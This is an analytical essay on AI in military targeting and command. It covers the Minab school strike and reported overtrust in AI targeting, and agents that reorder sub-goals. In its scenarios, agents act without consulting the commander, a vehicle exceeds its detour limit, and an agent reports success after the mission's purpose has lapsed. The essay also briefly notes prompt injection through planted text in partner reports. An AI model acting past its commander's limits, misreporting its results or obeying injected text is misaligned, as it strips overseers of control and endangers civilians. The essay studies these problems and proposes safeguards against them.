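Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, the American headquarters for the Middle East, says the United States achieved its military objectives in less than forty days by degrading Iran's ability to project power and threaten the region. He also credits AI with reducing work that took hours or days to seconds. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who leads Air Force Special Operations Command, says AI cut the time to get threat intelligence to a cockpit from twenty or thirty minutes to two or three seconds. Conley's example is easier to accept, because a pilot under threat from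 a missile wants the warning as soon as possible, and an early warning doesn't interfere with any other aim.

Cooper's claim is harder to assess because it comes from the commander who ran the campaign, and because thousands of air strikes will degrade almost any country's forces to some extent. The number of targets struck measures effort. If a force destroys 300 launchers, the military result depends on whether the enemy had 400 or 4,000 and how quickly it can build more, and even a military success may not produce the political result. The campaign may well have met its objectives, but the count of 13,000 targets doesn't show whether it did.

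Brennan accepts that AI sped up the campaign but argues that analysts must still know when to question a machine's recommendations, because failing to do so can have harmful operational or strategic consequences. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September went further, warning that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. Neither warning is an argument against speed itself. When software saves a day of processing, a commander can use that day to think or to work through more targets. If her superiors judge the campaign by the number of targets struck, she will probably use it to work through more targets.

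### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian harm in war, reports that the strike killed at least 157 people, the vast majority of them children, and wounded at least 95. Other counts are somewhat higher. The school stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base and had once been inside its perimeter. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, which found that the school was walled off from the base sometime between 2013 and 2016.

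A United Nations fact-finding mission said on 17 September that it had reasonable grounds to believe the United States carried out the strike and that the strike was a war crime, according to Geo News' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026) reports that the mission also concluded the United States had aimed the missile at the school. If so, the missile did not hit the school by missing the base. Neither conclusion shows whether a person or a program put the building on the target list, or what the officer who approved the strike believed it to be.

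Anonymous sources gave conflicting answers to that last question in March. According to a Washington Post story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), one source said the United States had identified the building as a factory and approved it as a target. Another mentioned an arms depot in the same area and did not know whether the school was a mistake.

Officials at first told The New York Times (2026) that the strike probably reflected a common kind of human error in wartime. Just Security reports that an early military inquiry traced it to outdated target coding by the Defense Intelligence Agency. Investigators were still considering whether human analysts, an AI-assisted system or both had gone wrong, although officials thought an AI fault was unlikely.

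Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* explains why former military leaders agreed. The base did not move, so planners would have selected it in advance, probably from a list that Central Command has compiled over decades and military lawyers examine. People would have reviewed it again 24 to 48 hours before the strike. The military used AI mainly to find unknown or moving targets. This account of how the process should work is persuasive, but it comes largely from people describing the usual procedure, and the strike shows that the procedure failed somewhere.

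In July, three of CNN's sources shifted blame to senior military officials, who they said had received messages warning that the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted", according to *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (Reed, 2026). The targets went onto the strike list anyway. Analysts could not update all the information before the attack began, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. Costello, a critic quoted in that article, blamed "a desire to make the war a TV drama with big explosions", an accusation about motives that would be very hard to prove.

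In September, Bloomberg attributed a larger role to AI. According to *Bloomberg* (2026), a summary of that account in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, the Pentagon's internal investigation attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, late updates of satellite images and excessive trust in AI.

This need not contradict what officials said in March. An old record could have labelled the school as part of the base without any help from AI, and officers could then have trusted the software too much. For example, they may have assumed that a target Maven displayed with a weapon and a time had already passed a recent check. That would be an error of omission, in which people did not look because no alert prompted them to. The inquiry may have meant something else by excessive trust.

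More automation at a different stage might have saved the children. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the military missed a note that identified the building as a school. Some targeting experts hope that software could compare target lists with public services such as Google Maps and refer any mismatch to a person. This check doesn't require ranking aims, and a machine could do it for every target overnight.

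If CNN's sources are right, people made the most important priority decision in this case, and they could have made it without any software. Somebody allowed the strikes to begin with a full list although the checks were incomplete, which put the timing or scale of the opening attack above the risk of hitting the wrong building.

Software could still have affected which files stayed out of date. Suppose analysts had time to check 400 of 1,000 targets before the deadline. If they worked in order of military value, they would have started with missile launchers and command posts, and a minor naval base beside a school might have been number 700 and gone unchecked. A ranking made to speed up the attack would then also have determined which civilians benefited from a second check.

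### What the public record leaves out

The Pentagon does not appear to have published its inquiry as of early December 2026. Lawmakers demanded its release on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Airwars notes that by June the United States had said only that the attack "correlated" with American strikes on a Revolutionary Guard base, and had not officially admitted harming civilians. Outsiders therefore cannot check the reported finding about AI against the evidence behind it.

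The record does not establish whether Maven scored or ranked the Minab compound, or whether the compound came straight from the old list into the first day's plan. If Maven ranked it, the public does not know who chose the criteria or whether a commander adjusted them. It is also unclear whether the officials who received the warnings about old intelligence were the ones who approved the strike. The Decoder reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency, which oversees the military databases involved, did not directly address their flaws when Bloomberg contacted it.

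The suppliers may not know either. Amnesty International USA says that Anthropic's chief executive admitted in an interview that he did not know whether or how the company's software had helped to select targets in Iran, and that he said a human made the final decisions. A human probably did, but that person could have studied each file for an hour or approved a page of forty targets at once.

Records from the headquarters could distinguish these cases if they showed where the compound stood on the list, who or what put it there, what the approving officer could see on the screen, and how many minutes passed before the approval. Planning software can log most of this automatically, so the Pentagon may already have the answer.

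## Software agents that reorder goals during an operation

Most planning software stops once it has produced a plan or a list, but an agent keeps working after the commander has approved the plan. It breaks her goal into smaller ones and changes the order in which it works on them when circumstances change. Any of these changes can put one aim ahead of another hours after she last looked at the screen.

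### How an agent divides a goal

Davidovic, a researcher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, describes these agents as working in a cycle. A language model takes in the situation, plans steps, carries them out with tools such as databases and sensors, checks the results, and repeats until it has met the goal. Older systems needed their goals set in advance. They could raise an alert when something crossed a line on the map, but a commander could not tell them halfway through an operation that finding a hostage was now a priority.

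In her example, a commander tells an agent to "maintain air superiority over sector 7". The agent might create sub-goals for surveillance, identifying threats and coordinating interceptions. When a new radar track appears, the agent reorders these sub-goals without waiting for a person to do it. If communications fail or enemy troops attack on the ground, it may drop some sub-goals and write new ones.

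Suppose sector 7 contains the airfield and the town that the brigade is evacuating, and the agent has four fighters and one drone, which is watching the evacuation road. The agent could then set priorities at several points.

| Stage | What the agent does | Priority it sets |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the order | Takes "air superiority" to mean that no enemy aircraft may enter | Keeping the enemy out ranks above protecting the brigade's own flights |
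| Dividing the goal | Creates the three sub-goals | The evacuation has no sub-goal, so nothing reserves aircraft for it |
| A radar track appears | Sends the drone north to look | Identifying the track ranks above watching the buses |
| The drone's images are unclear | Labels the track hostile at 80 percent confidence, because a similar one came before an attack last week | Early interception ranks above the risk of hitting a civilian aircraft |
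| Choosing whether to ask | Sends two fighters without a message to the commander | Speed ranks above her chance to object |
| Contact with sector 8 fails | Drops the sub-goal of coordinating interceptions | Sector 7 ranks above its neighbour |

Reordering goals sets a priority only when it takes something away from another aim or exposes somebody else to danger. Pilots have to identify an aircraft before they can properly decide to intercept it, so putting identification first does neither. Sending the drone north would also be harmless if a second drone could watch the road. Both kinds of change may look like the same one-line update in the agent's queue.

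### Davidovic's argument

According to Davidovic, four features make these agents useful in war. Initiative lets an agent send another sensor when trees hide a vehicle, without asking an operator. Interpretation lets it compare a video of four vehicles with a patrol's report of "a small convoy" and treat a mismatch as a clue. Goal-directedness lets it rewrite its sub-goals when the situation changes. Memory may let it connect a quiet area with a similar one where an ambush followed.

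She argues that the same features move judgement from people to the system. An agent with initiative decides when the evidence is sufficient and when to consult a person. One that interprets instructions also decides what they require, and outsiders find it hard to inspect how it does so. When it writes sub-goals, it reformulates the commander's intent. Memory makes mistakes harder to recognise because the agent may act differently in two situations that look identical to an observer, who cannot tell whether the difference reflects additional information or an error.

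Davidovic then asks what human judgement is for. People variously want it for safety, to keep somebody responsible, or to protect human dignity or stable institutions. She proposes that a person's judgement must at least form part of an ordinary explanation of why the outcome happened and what justified it, a minimum that should satisfy all of these aims. A force often strikes one target rather than another mainly because of how somebody combined and interpreted the data. She concludes that if an agent did that work, a person's approval at the end does not meet the minimum. Using such agents to combine data or manage battles where lives are at stake would therefore break the international commitments to human judgement.

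One objection is that people exercise judgement when they design and test the agent. Davidovic accepts that people need not make every decision, but replies that their judgement no longer explains the result once the two are too far removed from each other. She thinks an agent that writes its own sub-goals and learns from its own history has passed that point.

Another is that people could supervise the agent while it works. She takes this more seriously, but argues that only another AI system could keep up with the volume of processing. The human supervisors would then be judging whether the second system was working properly, not whether the convoy was hostile.

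Critics also say that a person still makes the final decision. This is the American position, as Admiral Cooper of Central Command said in March: "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (quoted by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University). Davidovic answers with a murder case in which a police officer tells a prosecutor that a witness saw the suspect nearby and that the suspect owns the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that proves an alibi. The prosecutor signs the charge, but anyone asking why an innocent person was in court would point to the missing video.

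The comparison is a convincing argument against relying on final approval alone. It is less convincing as proof that human judgement has disappeared, because the commander's order explains why the fighters were over sector 7. An order can explain an action more or less fully, and Davidovic acknowledges that how much distance is too much is still a central question.

Human staffs also filter what a commander sees. A captain who marks a road as impassable meets Davidovic's minimum because he is a person, but the commander contributes no more judgement to that decision than she would if a software agent had made it. Her control over priorities depends more on whether she can find out what was left out and restore it than on whether a person or an agent left it out.

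Davidovic also says that even if programmers wrote explicit rules for when an agent must consult a person, a language model would still interpret them. That is true of a rule such as "ask if the danger to civilians rises sharply", but an ordinary program can enforce "ask before committing the last two fighters" by counting the fighters and blocking the order. Her recommendations include control software that no language model interprets, new methods of testing, and limits on how far human judgement may be from the outcome. She considers a ban unrealistic and calls nominal human sign-off "window dressing" that distracts from these measures.

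### What Agent Network leaves to commanders

The Pentagon's Agent Network is the closest public case, although its published descriptions do not show how its agents handle sub-goals. The Department of War promises operational testing and oversight throughout the network's development. The department's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, says the network keeps "human judgment at the center of every targeting decision". Officials say commanders still decide which targets to select and strike.

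MeriTalk reports that the agents will recommend courses of action and speed up tasks that now require people to coordinate across systems and teams. People often decide whose request comes first as part of that coordination. If two brigades want the same drone, the one that waits may lose a patrol, even though nobody made a targeting decision. The release does not say whether an agent may reassign a drone by itself or which changes it must refer to a commander. The assurance therefore covers the final decision, like the prosecutor's signature in Davidovic's murder case, but not earlier choices that shape it, like the police officer's choice of evidence.

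Such questions will become harder to answer as agents start to assign one another work. Army Cyber Command has "mapped out" an entire Cyber Protection Team composed of agents, including network analysts, according to DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026). In a team like that, one agent's sub-goal can become another agent's order. The defence security official who told Defense One about the enthusiasm for agents also expected governing all of them to be nearly impossible.

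### Delegating within a commander's limits

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose extending mission command, which already lets people work without constant supervision, to machines. The commander would be responsible for the mission. They reject the idea that people must closely control machines while the machines operate. An army gains little from an autonomous vehicle if an operator has to watch it constantly, and the enemy can jam the link that the operator depends on. They would even let a machine divide its mission and pass the parts to other machines, a practice that worries Davidovic.

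A fictional evacuation illustrates the idea. A soldier needs surgery and enemy air defences rule out a helicopter, so the commander uses an uncrewed ground vehicle. The vehicle offers her a fast but exposed route, a partly covered one, and a slow, well-hidden one. She chooses the partly covered route and tells the vehicle to put concealment above speed. It must report immediately if its risk of detection rises above normal limits, and notify her "with a recommendation" if a change of route would add more than 5 percent to the journey. Before leaving, the vehicle repeats the mission and its main limits back to her.

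On the way, it slows down to raise less dust, which adds 2 to 3 percent, and tells her. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the only detour that keeps it hidden adds 7 percent. It sends a message, learns that the message has not arrived, and takes the detour anyway. The commander hears about the detour partway through and approves it.

If the journey was due to take an hour, the limit allowed three extra minutes and the detour took just over four. Few officers would object to exceeding the limit by about a minute. But the same reasoning, that the purpose outweighs the limit, could justify a detour of 40 minutes, during which the soldier might die. The order did not say what the vehicle should do if nobody answered, and it set no second limit for that case. By the time the commander replied, turning back might have taken longer than going on, so she may have had little choice but to approve.

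The vehicle therefore went beyond executing her decision by setting how much extra delay the casualty should bear for the sake of concealment. NATO's definition of mission command combines central intent with "decentralised execution", but *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* warns that mission command becomes "a rather empty concept" if only execution is delegated to human subordinates. A subordinate with real freedom to choose a method will sometimes have to choose between aims, and so will a machine with the same freedom.

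### Building intent into the software

In *Synthesized Command & Control* (Breaking Defense, 2026), Elise Annett and James Giordano of the US National Defense University see the same weakness in final approval as Davidovic. They argue that by the time a person reviews a strike for approval, the system may already have positioned forces and ranked targets in ways that leave little choice. Requiring approval at every earlier step would sacrifice the speed that makes AI attractive, so they propose building the commander's intent into the software as constraints and weights that apply to everything it does.

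The SYNTHComm model sorts an agent's behaviour by how often it changes, from lasting elements such as intent and policy at low frequencies to quick reactions to local events at high ones. At each frequency *f*, A(*f*) is the agent's own activity and W(*f*) is the weight that the commander's priorities and accepted risks give it. Applying W to A produces the resulting behaviour, S(*f*). If the weighting works by multiplication, a reaction with a strength of 10 and a weight of 0.3 near a town would be reduced to 3. The lasting elements keep their strength, so the agent can adapt quickly without drifting from its purpose.

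This would apply a commander's priorities much earlier than an approval button does, but how often something changes is a poor guide to how much it matters. Sending the last drone away from the evacuation road is a quick reaction to a local event, yet it could cause more deaths than a week of policy changes. The article also does not explain how to turn a commander's words into W(*f*), and it reports no test. It defines S(*f*) as the resulting behaviour in the text but as "supervisory constraints" in the diagram's caption, so the mathematics is still closer to an analogy than to a design.

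Other publications on the model would keep humans more directly involved. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, from the university's Institute for National Strategic Studies, would give software more freedom to gather and sort intelligence but require immediate human approval for designating and engaging targets. The institute's *Losing the Loop* argues that the danger grows when human engagement weakens, not simply when machines become more autonomous. Davidovic would object to the extra freedom for intelligence work because she thinks most of the decision happens there. A commander could reduce the disagreement by setting weights for the intelligence work too, such as how much drone time must stay on the road.

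### If war outruns human thought

James Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College, expects even less human involvement. In *Humanity's Last Order* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), he predicts that after 2030 AI will control at least the decisive opening battles, and that any country that insists on human approval or supervision will lose them. He would have people decide whether to start a war, but wants forces ready to defend themselves without authorisation if an enemy attacks first.

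In Lacey's scenario, agents at several levels reassign forces. If a swarm of 10,000 drones with ten targets loses 1,000 on the first, a tactical agent redistributes some of the other 9,000. If losses in the Taiwan Strait become too heavy, a higher-level agent may bring in forces from other regions or abandon operations there. All the agents follow a commander's intent, probably tens of thousands of pages long, which Lacey calls the "first and last order" the commander gives. Officers would have to write moral limits into it beforehand, because the system would otherwise pursue its goals without any.

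Lacey is probably right about some decisions. If hundreds of drones are seconds from an airfield, no commander can choose which to shoot first. But the largest decisions in his scenario are the slowest to carry out. A drone that flies at 200 kilometres an hour needs three hours to cover 600 kilometres, and ships from another region need days. A commander who takes ten minutes to decide whether to abandon the Strait adds little to those travel times. Lacey also cites the 13,000 strikes on Iran as evidence of speed, but according to Cooper, people made the final decisions in that campaign.

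At two minutes a page, a commander would need about 667 hours, or 67 ten-hour days, to read a 20,000-page intent. Lacey expects AI systems to help write the document and staffs to keep updating it. The commander could know the main priorities but not every rule that might override them. The staff would also have to foresee situations that usually become clear only once the fighting has started. Lacey warns that such AI systems may fail in situations outside their training.

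### How far an agent resembles a subordinate

All three proposals assume to some extent that an agent can carry out a commander's intent much as a junior officer does. The US Army bases mission command on competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance, as War on the Rocks summarises it. Hepworth and colleagues assess all of these but competence, and rule out only mutual trust for machines. A 2020 assessment they cite had judged shared understanding, intent, orders and initiative only partly applicable, and they changed all four to "yes".

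They base the change mainly on the evacuation story, which can explain the idea but cannot show that a real vehicle would behave so well. They also admit that researchers have not defined what it means for a machine to share an understanding, or measured whether one does. Their "yes" on risk acceptance rests on the view that machines are well suited to it because they can calculate risks, but calculating a risk is not the same as deciding to accept it.

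Shared training helps a commander predict what a junior officer will do. An officer who can plan a river crossing can almost certainly read a map. Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, points out that commanders can't make this kind of inference about AI. In tests by the evaluation group METR, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts, but failed twice on a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. Nichols, an Air Force cyber officer, wants commanders to treat agents as subordinates but, because of this unevenness, to judge them by their results on particular tasks. His own experience with agents comes from a hobby in which he uses them to find cheap computer parts.

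A commander can also misread an agent's behaviour as loyalty or good sense. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that keeps following the platoon sergeant because a fault in its training makes it favour the most familiar beacon. The soldiers might think it has bonded with him.

Officers and software agents are harder to compare on their ability to refuse orders. A lieutenant may refuse to fire on a crowd even if it ends his career. Suppliers also train models to refuse some requests, and a machine that does not fear a superior could refuse more reliably than a frightened officer. But the supplier chooses what the model refuses, sometimes to limit its liability or to comply with a foreign government, as Nichols notes, and the commander may not know about these refusals until she needs the agent. Officers also differ from one another, so if a hundred of them receive a bad order,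 a few may object and alert the rest, whereas a hundred copies of one model may all obey or all refuse.

Nobody can punish a software agent, so the responsibility that a human subordinate would share falls back on the commander, as Nichols argues. The commander therefore has a good reason to delegate less to an agent than to an equally capable captain, unless she has much better evidence of how the agent will behave.

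Perhaps the most important question is whether an agent can recognise that the intent no longer fits the situation. Suppose the hospital moves its patients to another town while the convoy is on the road. A good officer would realise that fuel for the old building is now pointless and find out where the patients had gone. An agent whose sub-goals all mention the old building might deliver the fuel on time and report success. Current language models can make this connection, but in the tests on hidden constraints they often failed to use a relevant fact they had.

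Shattuck and Woods's experiment showed that human officers set a lower standard for agents to meet than one might assume. An agent might already do better on a similar test, but nobody appears to have published the comparison. Its advantage would be greatest when the commander had described the change in advance. If nobody foresaw the change, the commander would want to know whether the agent at least stops and asks.

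### Which changes should return to the commander

Three questions help decide which changes an agent may make: whether the change takes anything from another aim, whether somebody can undo it before it does harm, and whether the commander has already accepted that kind of loss. These questions are more useful than importance alone, because a commander can make even a very important decision in advance, such as the decision to fire at an incoming missile. For the agent in sector 7, the answers might lead to the following division.

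| Proposed change | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Turn a spare drone towards a new radar track | The agent |
| Send two fighters to identify the track, with two still guarding the evacuation flights | The agent, which tells the commander at once |
| Shoot down a missile heading for the airfield | The agent, under a rule the commander approved beforehand |
| Take the only drone off the evacuation road | The commander |
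| Treat an unidentified aircraft as hostile on weaker evidence than before | The commander |
| Stop defending the town in order to save the airfield | The commander |
| Continue although the reason for the mission has gone | The commander |

The commander should limit each change an agent makes and also set an overall minimum, such as 50 minutes of drone time over the road in every hour. Suppose the agent may cut that time by up to 5 percent at each change. Ten cuts of 5 percent would leave only about 60 percent of the original time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60), although each cut was within the limit.

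Referring too many changes to the commander would defeat the purpose. If the agent makes 200 changes an hour and refers 2 percent of them, she has four decisions an hour, with 15 minutes for each. If it refers 20 percent, she has one every 90 seconds and will probably start approving whatever it recommends. An agent that refers changes this often may need broader limits, or the operation may have changed so much that she should restate her priorities.

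### When communications fail

An agent that loses contact with its commander can stop, withdraw, continue within its existing limits or act with more freedom. The right choice depends on the task. If a vehicle carrying a wounded soldier stops, the soldier may die, but a drone searching for a target can usually turn back without harming anyone. The commander should choose a response for each kind of action before the operation begins, because she cannot do so once contact is lost.

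The enemy will try to exploit whatever rule the commander chooses for agents that lose contact. Jamming will stop the force if its agents halt when the link fails. If they gain more freedom instead, jamming gives the enemy some control over when human limits apply. One sensible compromise is to leave an agent that loses contact free to protect and rescue people, but not to expand its authority to attack. This rule would still need an exception for immediate self-defence.

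Two more sentences in the order to the evacuation vehicle could have covered a loss of contact with the commander: "If you cannot reach me, you may take up to ten extra minutes to stay hidden. After that, take the fastest road, even if the enemy may see you." The commander would then have decided when the soldier's life outweighs concealment, and the vehicle would only have had to measure the time.

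Lacey would send some agents along with the swarms so that they can keep working when cut off. Nichols warns that an agent which depends on a distant data centre may not work without its link, and that a dispute with the supplier can disable it before the enemy does. An agent on board avoids that problem, but the information it acts on becomes increasingly out of date while it is cut off.

Several agents may lose their communication links at once. One may move its drone off the evacuation road because its last report showed another drone on the way there, while the agent controlling that drone has already sent it north. Both agents followed their orders, but no drone is watching the buses. When the links return, each agent should report what it has changed before changing anything else, because the commander may have moved the same aircraft in the meantime.

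## Interface and system requirements

An agent must be able to read, but not change, the commander's ranking of aims, her limits, the risks she accepts and the rules for what it may do when it loses contact. Most headquarters scatter these over several orders and lists, and planning tools add their own defaults and inferences. A headquarters can prevent much of the resulting confusion in how it sets up its software and planning routine, although every safeguard takes time.

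### A priority statement the software cannot change

The system should keep the commander's priorities in one short document, separate from the plan, the chat history and the supplier's instructions to the model. Every planning tool reads this document, but only the commander, or a deputy she has named, can change it.

A single shared statement of the commander's priorities and intent would keep gunners from working from last week's target list while convoy planners work from tonight's intent. It would also help AI agents that share a planning task. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase et al., 2026) describes a hypothetical planning system that assigns supply, strikes and intelligence collection to three separate agents. Each agent returns a sound plan, but the plans may assume different force positions and timelines, and the conflict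 appears only when the system combines them. Agents that use the same priority ranking and deadlines would make fewer assumptions of their own.

The lock on editing matters because a language model may treat text it retrieves as an instruction. Richard and colleagues cite research in which commands hidden in outside documents changed what a model did. An agent that reads a partner's reports might act on the sentence "the bridge is now the priority", whether an enemy planted it or a liaison officer wrote it in good faith. A lock cannot stop a model from misreading the commander's statement, but it preserves a correct copy that people can compare with the plan.

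Writing the statement may take ten minutes, but keeping it current is harder. If the commander changes her mind on the phone at 02:00 and nobody updates the document, every tool will follow the old ranking. Each shift therefore needs a named deputy to keep the statement current, and the screen should show when somebody last confirmed it. The 101st Airborne officers writing for the Modern War Institute recommend naming a validator for each type of document, and they consider a brigade that adopts AI without such controls worse off than one that does not adopt it. They base this on one rotation without a comparison, but the errors their section chiefs caught make the claim plausible.

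### Read-back and the origin of each priority

Before planning, the software should restate the priorities and spell out what follows from them. Repeating "avoid the south bridge" would show only that it had copied the words. A more useful read-back is, "If mines close the longer road, I will report that no plan exists." The commander can then reply that she would use the bridge in that case. In Shattuck and Woods's experiment, human subordinates acted as their superior intended only about a third of the time. There is therefore plenty of misunderstanding to catch, but the experiment does not show how much of it a read-back would catch.

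The system should also label where each entry came from. After the read-back, the priority statement for the fuel convoy might look like this:

| Entry | Origin | Effect on the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Get fuel to the hospital before the generators stop | Commander, 18:10 | Ranks first |
| Stay off the south bridge while the longer road is open | Commander, 18:25, corrected after read-back | Limit |
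| Enemy units may escape to the east | Commander, 18:10 | Accepted risk |
| Keep one company in reserve | Division order | Limit |
| Arrival time ranks above escort losses | Inferred by the model | None until the commander confirms it |
| 50 metres between vehicles | Supplier's default | Applies unless somebody changes it |

An inferred entry that puts lives at stake should have no effect until a person confirms it. A harmless default can apply at once if its label stays visible. Labels also have to remain in place when the shift changes. In another of Richard and colleagues' scenarios, a system that tracks ships for a naval force passes its inferences and observations to the next officer on watch without distinguishing them. An officer who starts at 06:00 could then mistake a guess from midnight for something the commander ordered.

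If a plan contains 60 inferred values and each takes 20 seconds to check, confirming them all takes 20 minutes, and tired officers will start approving entries without reading them. The software can shorten the list by trying a different value for each entry and asking first about those that change the recommended plan. This method cannot find an aim that nobody entered, so the staff should also ask who is missing from the statement but could be hurt by the plan.

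*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether cognitive forcing functions, which make people think before they can accept a machine's output, help them catch mistakes. The 214 participants reviewed AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted mistake: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, another had to say what would happen if the most important step changed or failed, and a third did both. A control group only clicked "Proceed".

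People who identified assumptions accepted flawed work least often, and people who answered the what-if question accepted it most often. Only the difference between these two groups was statistically significant, so the experiment does not show that identifying assumptions is better than having no prompt. In an analysis that adjusted for personal differences, the assumptions group was less accurate than the control group. This result may come from a coding error, because the same analysis shows people doing better on the tasks with planted mistakes, although their raw scores on those tasks were worse.

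None of the prompts significantly increased workload. Participants found the what-if question more helpful, but it did not reduce their mistakes. A headquarters should therefore test its prompts rather than ask officers which they prefer.

### Trade-offs instead of a single recommendation

Beside each plan's total score, the screen should show its consequences in people, hours and vehicles, and the smallest change in the commander's priorities that would put another plan first. With this display, the commander at the airfield would have seen that "twice as important" made two plans tie exactly. A change in a factual estimate can also reverse the ranking. Suppose the estimated chance of shelling at the bridge is 20 percent. If the ranking would reverse at 22 percent, the staff should recheck the estimate, but if it would reverse only at 70 percent, they can probably move on.

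The calculation is quick, but the results take time to read because five plans and three aims produce many possible flip points. The screen should therefore start with the one or two that the commander could most easily cross by changing her mind or learning something new.

A bolder design leaves out the recommendation and gives evidence for and against each option. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) compared the two designs on a simulated social network. The 450 participants had to report illegal posts and choose the German law each one broke. A third saw one recommended law with a short reason, another third saw arguments for and against several laws, and the rest had no AI. The researchers gave each participant with AI correct advice on one illegal post and wrong advice on another.

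| Measure | One recommendation | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Correct answers when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

Which design is better depends on how often the AI is wrong. If it is wrong in a share *e* of cases, the arguments gain 28 × *e* percentage points and lose 4.7 × (1 − *e*). The gain is larger than the loss when *e* exceeds about 0.14, or one case in seven. This threshold is rough because the 4.7-point loss was small enough to be due to chance. The arguments helped less when the AI's suggestion was plainly irrelevant, and they did not improve the reasons people wrote for their choices.

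The task had correct answers, so the result applies most directly to the factual parts of a plan, but it suggests how strongly one preselected option can attract people who would otherwise have chosen differently. A balanced layout can also mislead if the arguments are lopsided. In the wrong cases, the researchers gave the incorrect law the stronger arguments, and about a quarter of participants still got the answer wrong.

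Recommendations can also change how much evidence people demand. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. The AI was right 70 percent of the time. Accuracy was similar with and without recommendations, but people who saw a recommendation accepted a theme on weaker evidence, and knowing more about the task did not prevent this. People who received evidence without a recommendation kept roughly the same standard as people without AI, but they took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who saw a simple recommendation.

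The lower standard, which Benk and Miller call a "hidden bias", was not necessarily harmful, because the participants were very cautious to begin with and the recommendations moved them closer to a neutral standard. A commander should worry about such a shift when she decides whether a building is a lawful target, and much less when she chooses where to park trucks. It therefore makes sense to reserve single recommendations for routine choices where the software has a good record, and to spend the extra time on choices about whom to put at risk.

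### Shared planning on the Mars rovers

NASA had to divide planning between people and software in 2004, when the rovers Spirit and Opportunity landed on Mars. Each Martian day, scientists requested more photographs, measurements and drives than the rovers' power, time and memory allowed, and the ground team had only hours to produce a safe plan. The team used MAPGEN, which combined an automatic planner from NASA's Ames Research Center with a plan editor from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Scientists assigned priorities to their requests, and the software scheduled them within the rules on power, timing and which instruments could run at the same time.

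The developers did not expect MAPGEN to evaluate the plan as a whole, because they could not encode everything that made one day's science better than another's. For example, a geologist might give up a high-priority measurement to keep a series of less important photographs complete. The operator could therefore drag an activity to another time, and the software would move other activities to keep the plan valid.

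MAPGEN could plan a whole day automatically, but operators preferred to add activities in small groups because they found the resulting plans easier to understand. When an activity did not fit, they wanted to know why, but the tool explained too little.

A brigade's tool could work similarly. If the commander moved the convoy to the longer road, the software would adjust the escort's timings and show her the drawbacks of the change. Planning in small steps is slower than generating the whole plan at once, but it gives her more chances to notice that one of her aims has been sacrificed for another. The rover teams had an easier task in one respect, because they had no adversary trying to deceive them.

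### Several framings, and where each one fails

A commander can adjust every detail of a plan without questioning how the software has described the problem. Planners at U.S. Forces Japan avoided this by generating competing accounts of their command's roles and looking for where each failed. A planning system could make this practice routine by producing several framings, each with a different aim ranked first, and listing which aim each framing compromises most and what event would make it untenable.

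The convoy could be treated as a medical emergency, a fight for control of the road or an operation to protect the town's residents. Treating it as a medical emergency puts the families by the bridge at risk, and the plan fails if the enemy closes the bridge before the trucks arrive. Protecting the residents means sending the trucks the long way round, and that plan fails if the generators run out of fuel sooner than expected. With both plans in front of her, the commander can see that she is choosing between two groups of civilians.

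Denzel wants staffs to present the failures and the framings in a form others can audit. He argues that officers who merely acknowledge the need for human judgement may carry on as before. An inspector could easily apply his standard by checking whether a briefing lists who loses under each plan.

The evidence for this method is mainly Denzel's own experience. Three framings at five minutes each also add 15 minutes to a briefing. Framings from the same model may all miss the same issue, as the students and the model did when neither raised Taiwan, so at least one should come from a staff officer who has not read the others.

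### Limits that return a decision to the commander

Once an operation begins, an ordinary program should check every order an agent proposes before a drone or unit receives it. If the order exceeds one of the commander's limits, the program should block it and send the decision back to her. Richard and colleagues describe languages for writing such rules, and systems that verify a policy before deployment and then compare each action with it.

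Some contracts require an agent to comply only with a stated probability. These may be adequate for minor limits but not for those that protect lives. An agent that respects a limit in 99.9 percent of its actions and takes 200 actions an hour will break that limit about five times a day.

The rules should describe an action's effect as well as its type. In one of Richard and colleagues' scenarios, an agent proposes two reassignments. One moves a maintenance unit between support areas, and the other removes the unit that screens the main effort an hour before it goes into action. A rule that permits "unit reassignments" would allow both. A better rule would return any change that takes protection away from the main effort or from people named in the priority statement.

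Someone with tactical experience has to write these rules before the operation, and some of them will block harmless changes. The staff should review the blocked orders after each exercise and loosen rules that interrupt the commander without protecting anyone.

### A record of who changed what

The system should record every change to a priority, including the old and new versions, the time, the person or program responsible, and what the approving officer could see. Such a record might have settled the open questions about the Minab strike.

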